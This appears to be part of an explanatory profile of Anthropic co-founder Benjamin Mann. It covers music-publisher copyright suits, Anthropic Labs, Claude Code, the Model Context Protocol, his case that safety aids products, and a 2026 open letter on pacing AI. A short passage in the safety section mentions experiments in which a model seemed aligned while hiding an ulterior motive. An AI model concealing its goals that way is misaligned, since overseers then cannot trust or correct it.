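The publishers want more than $3 billion, but most of that probably has little to do with Mann. They list 714 songs for the downloads and 20,517 for their claims about Claude's training and output, which they bring only against Anthropic. At the maximum of $150,000 per song, the first list comes to $107 million and the second to about $3.1 billion. Both lists are only examples, so the totals could be higher.

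Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the claim that Claude reproduces lyrics. Amodei has asked the court to dismiss the claim that he directly infringed copyright. Mann would find it harder to argue for the same dismissal, since the publishers say he ran the LibGen download himself.

The publishers have dropped one claim, for vicarious infringement, which means profiting from someone else's infringement while having the power to stop it. They dropped it after the Supreme Court narrowed this area of law in a case about the internet provider Cox. Lee approved the change and left them free to bring the claim again. According to AI Musicpreneur, a trade site, the publishers are still pursuing the co-founders for contributory infringement, which means helping others to infringe, over the BitTorrent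 downloads.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music filed a similar suit, *Complaint* (2026), on 28 August against the same three defendants, including Mann. According to Fortune (2026), the publishers accuse them of taking lyrics and sheet music from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and of copying lyrics from licensed websites. This case could be larger, since Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that it covers "tens of thousands" of songs. These are also allegations, and no court has held Mann personally liable for any of the downloads.

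## What has he led in Anthropic's product work?

Mann founded Anthropic Labs, the team that developed the coding tool Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol, and now runs it with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. Other engineers on the team invented both products. Mann no longer does AI research.

### From research to products

Mann says in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* that he has had about 15 roles at the company. He ran security for a while, managed the operations team while the president was on leave, and crawled under tables to plug in cables. He also says he started the product team "from scratch" and persuaded the whole company that it needed a product.

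Mann is the only source for this, and he gives no date. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, and research papers still credited him with work on pretraining systems that winter, so he probably moved to products in 2022 or early 2023. The enormous success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, may have helped him persuade people.

In a July 2025 interview, Mann said he had started Labs "about a year ago". eWeek's *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion* (2026) also dates it to mid-2024, when it had two people. Mann began by hiring a manager, whom Lenny's Newsletter identifies as Raph Lee. The team had been renamed Frontiers by the time of the interview, but later went back to Labs. Mann's title that July was technical lead for product engineering.

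Anthropic expanded the team in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Labs*, Krieger stepped down as chief product officer to build products alongside Mann, and Ami Vora took over the main product organisation. Mann is therefore responsible for experiments, and Vora's organisation for the products that millions of people already use. Dina reported in late October 2026 that Mann and Krieger were still leading Labs together, and nothing suggests that this has changed since.

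### How Labs works

Labs builds for models that don't exist yet. If a model can do something 20% of the time, Mann expects a later one to do it reliably, so he wants the product ready when that model arrives. He bases this on research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a team whose model can handle one-hour tasks should plan for tasks of nearly two hours in six months and more than three hours in a year.

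A Labs engineer starts with a quick prototype and tries it on colleagues and outside partners. In its *Software Engineer, Labs* job advertisement, Anthropic asks for people who are "willing to kill your own projects when the data says to" and don't mind working on something that might be gone in three months. Labs releases promising prototypes as research previews, unfinished versions for early users. If one succeeds, a full product team takes it over. Labs engineers also tell the researchers where the models fall short, so a failed prototype can still help improve the next model.

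Anthropic advertises the team's successes but does not appear to have said how many projects the team has canceled, so it is hard to tell whether the method works well or Labs just had two very good ideas early on.

### Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent for programming. The user describes a change, and Claude reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if something breaks.

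Boris Cherny, an engineer from Meta, joined Labs in September 2024 and built the first version. He confirmed to the journalist Casey Newton that nobody had told him to make a coding product. He was trying to learn Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other programs use Claude, and his early prototype controlled the music on his computer.

According to *Inside Anthropic Labs* (Cuofano, 2026), Mann was Cherny's manager and told him to build for the model that Anthropic would have in six months. At first the tool was barely usable, and Cherny used it for perhaps 10% of his own code. Then Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Cuofano writes a business newsletter and is not a first-hand source, but Mann gave Rachitsky almost the same advice: "don't build for today". Cuofano's account also fits with Cherny's, since Mann could have told him which model to design for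 without telling him what to make.

Claude Code ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. At the time, most AI coding tools worked inside a code editor and suggested the next few lines. Mann says the team expected programmers to start handing over whole tasks, and a terminal suited that because it works almost anywhere, including on remote machines and in automated testing systems.

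Anthropic released the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and the full version in May. It says Claude Code "grew from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months", but when it first announced the milestone, it counted the six months from the full release to November. Growth from the research preview took about nine months. The billion dollars was a run rate, meaning that Claude Code was earning about $83 million a month, not that it had already earned a billion. In February 2026, Anthropic put the run rate at more than $2.5 billion.

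The tool also spread beyond programmers. Mann said in July 2025 that Anthropic's lawyers were using it to mark up documents and its finance staff to analyse revenue, and that the company would make something easier for them to use than a terminal. In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Cowork, which brings the same kind of agent to the desktop. Anthropic also credits Labs with Cowork, in a post quoted by eWeek.

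### The Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text. To search a company's files or send an email, it needs other software to carry out the action and return the results. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool, so connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 110.

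The tool's owner runs a small program called an MCP server, which lists what the tool can do and what information each action needs. The AI application puts this list in the model's prompt. When the model writes a request to use the tool, the application sends the request to the server and adds the result to the prompt so the model can continue.

Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP, and Anthropic made it freely available in November 2024. Anthropic calls it the industry standard and says it had 100 million downloads a month by January 2026. The number of people using it is probably much smaller, because automated systems often download a new copy each time they build or test a program. OpenAI's adoption of MCP in March 2025 is better evidence that it is the standard, because OpenAI could have promoted its own. Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation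 in December 2025 and no longer controls it alone.

### How much of this is Mann's work?

Mann told Rachitsky that MCP and Claude Code both "came out of that team", meaning Labs, which is true. The transcript has "Claude", but he must have meant Claude Code, since the Claude models are older than Labs. He doesn't claim to have invented either one.

He deserves credit for starting the team, for hiring people who had founded companies or worked at large ones, and for making them plan around future models. If Cuofano is right, Mann also let a new employee spend months on a tool that nobody had asked for and that barely worked, when many managers would have stopped it.

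But Cherny had the idea for Claude Code and built it. No public evidence shows that Mann did more for MCP than lead the team it came from. The revenue is even harder to credit to him, because it also depended on the researchers who trained the models and the product teams that turned a preview into something companies would pay for.

### His case that safety makes better products

Mann's main example of safety work helping Anthropic compete is Claude's character. When Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, people loved its personality. Mann says this was a direct result of alignment research by Amanda Askell and others on how a model should handle difficult conversations, including how to refuse a request without shutting the person down. Anthropic's early assistants had been bad at this.

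His second example is Constitutional AI. Customers can read the principles and decide whether they trust the model. He also says Claude is among the models least prone to flattery, because Anthropic didn't train it to maximise the time people spend with it.

This work probably made Claude more pleasant to use, but it is less clear whether it also reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Mann thinks it does, because both goals require the AI to understand what people mean and not just what they say. He compares the danger to a wish granted too literally, where everything you touch turns to gold. But a model could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Mann himself mentions laboratory experiments in which a model seemed aligned but had an ulterior motive. A friendly personality would not reveal such a motive, and might make it harder to notice.

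In another of Mann's examples, Anthropic built a prototype of a consumer application that let Claude operate a computer, but gave up launching it, at least for a while, because the company couldn't make it safe enough. Anthropic released only a version for developers, who could use it for things like automated software testing. Mann told this story to show that Anthropic isn't chasing attention, and it does support that.

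Mann sees this as an opportunity. People would have to trust an agent a great deal before giving it all their passwords, so the company that solves the safety problem could sell something its competitors can't. The argument is plausible, but it assumes customers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one and won't settle for a less safe one that is cheaper or comes out sooner.

He also argues that products help safety because, without a business, Anthropic would lack the money for future safety research and the influence to affect policy. He explains his own move out of research this way, and he tells people who want to help that they don't need to be researchers either.

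### Does Anthropic's success speed up the race?

In July 2025, Mann estimated a 50% chance of some form of superintelligence by about 2028 and a 0 to 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. He judges whether AI has reached superintelligence partly by an "economic Turing test". An AI passes the test for a particular job if an employer tries it out for a month or more, decides to hire it, and only then learns that it is a machine. He also said it would probably be too late to align a superintelligence once it existed.

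If so, safety researchers need time, and a company that makes AI more profitable may leave them with less of it, because successful products attract investment and give competitors a reason to hurry. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, hints at this worry in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He praises some of the company's decisions but says that its having very good models "is not entirely a good thing". He thinks Anthropic could be the best available company and still not be good enough.

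Some evidence for the objection comes from Mann's own area. Within about four months of the Claude Code preview, OpenAI and Google had both released coding agents for the terminal. Both companies were already working on AI for programming, so Claude Code may have changed the form of their products more than the timing. A more serious concern is that AI companies use coding agents to build their next models, so a better agent could speed up AI research.

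Anthropic once had a similar concern. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. In 2023, the company said it had begun releasing Claude after the gap between it and other public models had narrowed.

Mann does not appear to have replied to Mowshowitz. He would presumably still give his 2025 answer, that revenue pays for safety research and that a lab needs the best models to find their dangers before they cause harm outside the lab. He also said that things would not go well if companies just did whatever made the most money. None of this addresses how competitors respond to Anthropic's success. His position holds only if the extra safety research is worth more than the time lost.

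This looked harder to defend by autumn 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. In November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a trillion-dollar company that was losing allies in the safety movement. Anthropic now has far more money for research than it did when Mann started its product team, but it still needs a plan.

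### The July 2026 letter

Mann has since supported a way to slow the race down. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, which lists him as "Co-Founder, Anthropic". It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July and more than 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026).

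The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down later, but were not asking anyone to do so yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

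The letter comes closer than his interview to answering the objection about the race. The signatories acknowledged that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted a way for all the companies to slow down together. That is a good argument for coordination, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic's products have sped up the race.

Mann took little personal risk by signing the letter. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah and Krieger also signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.
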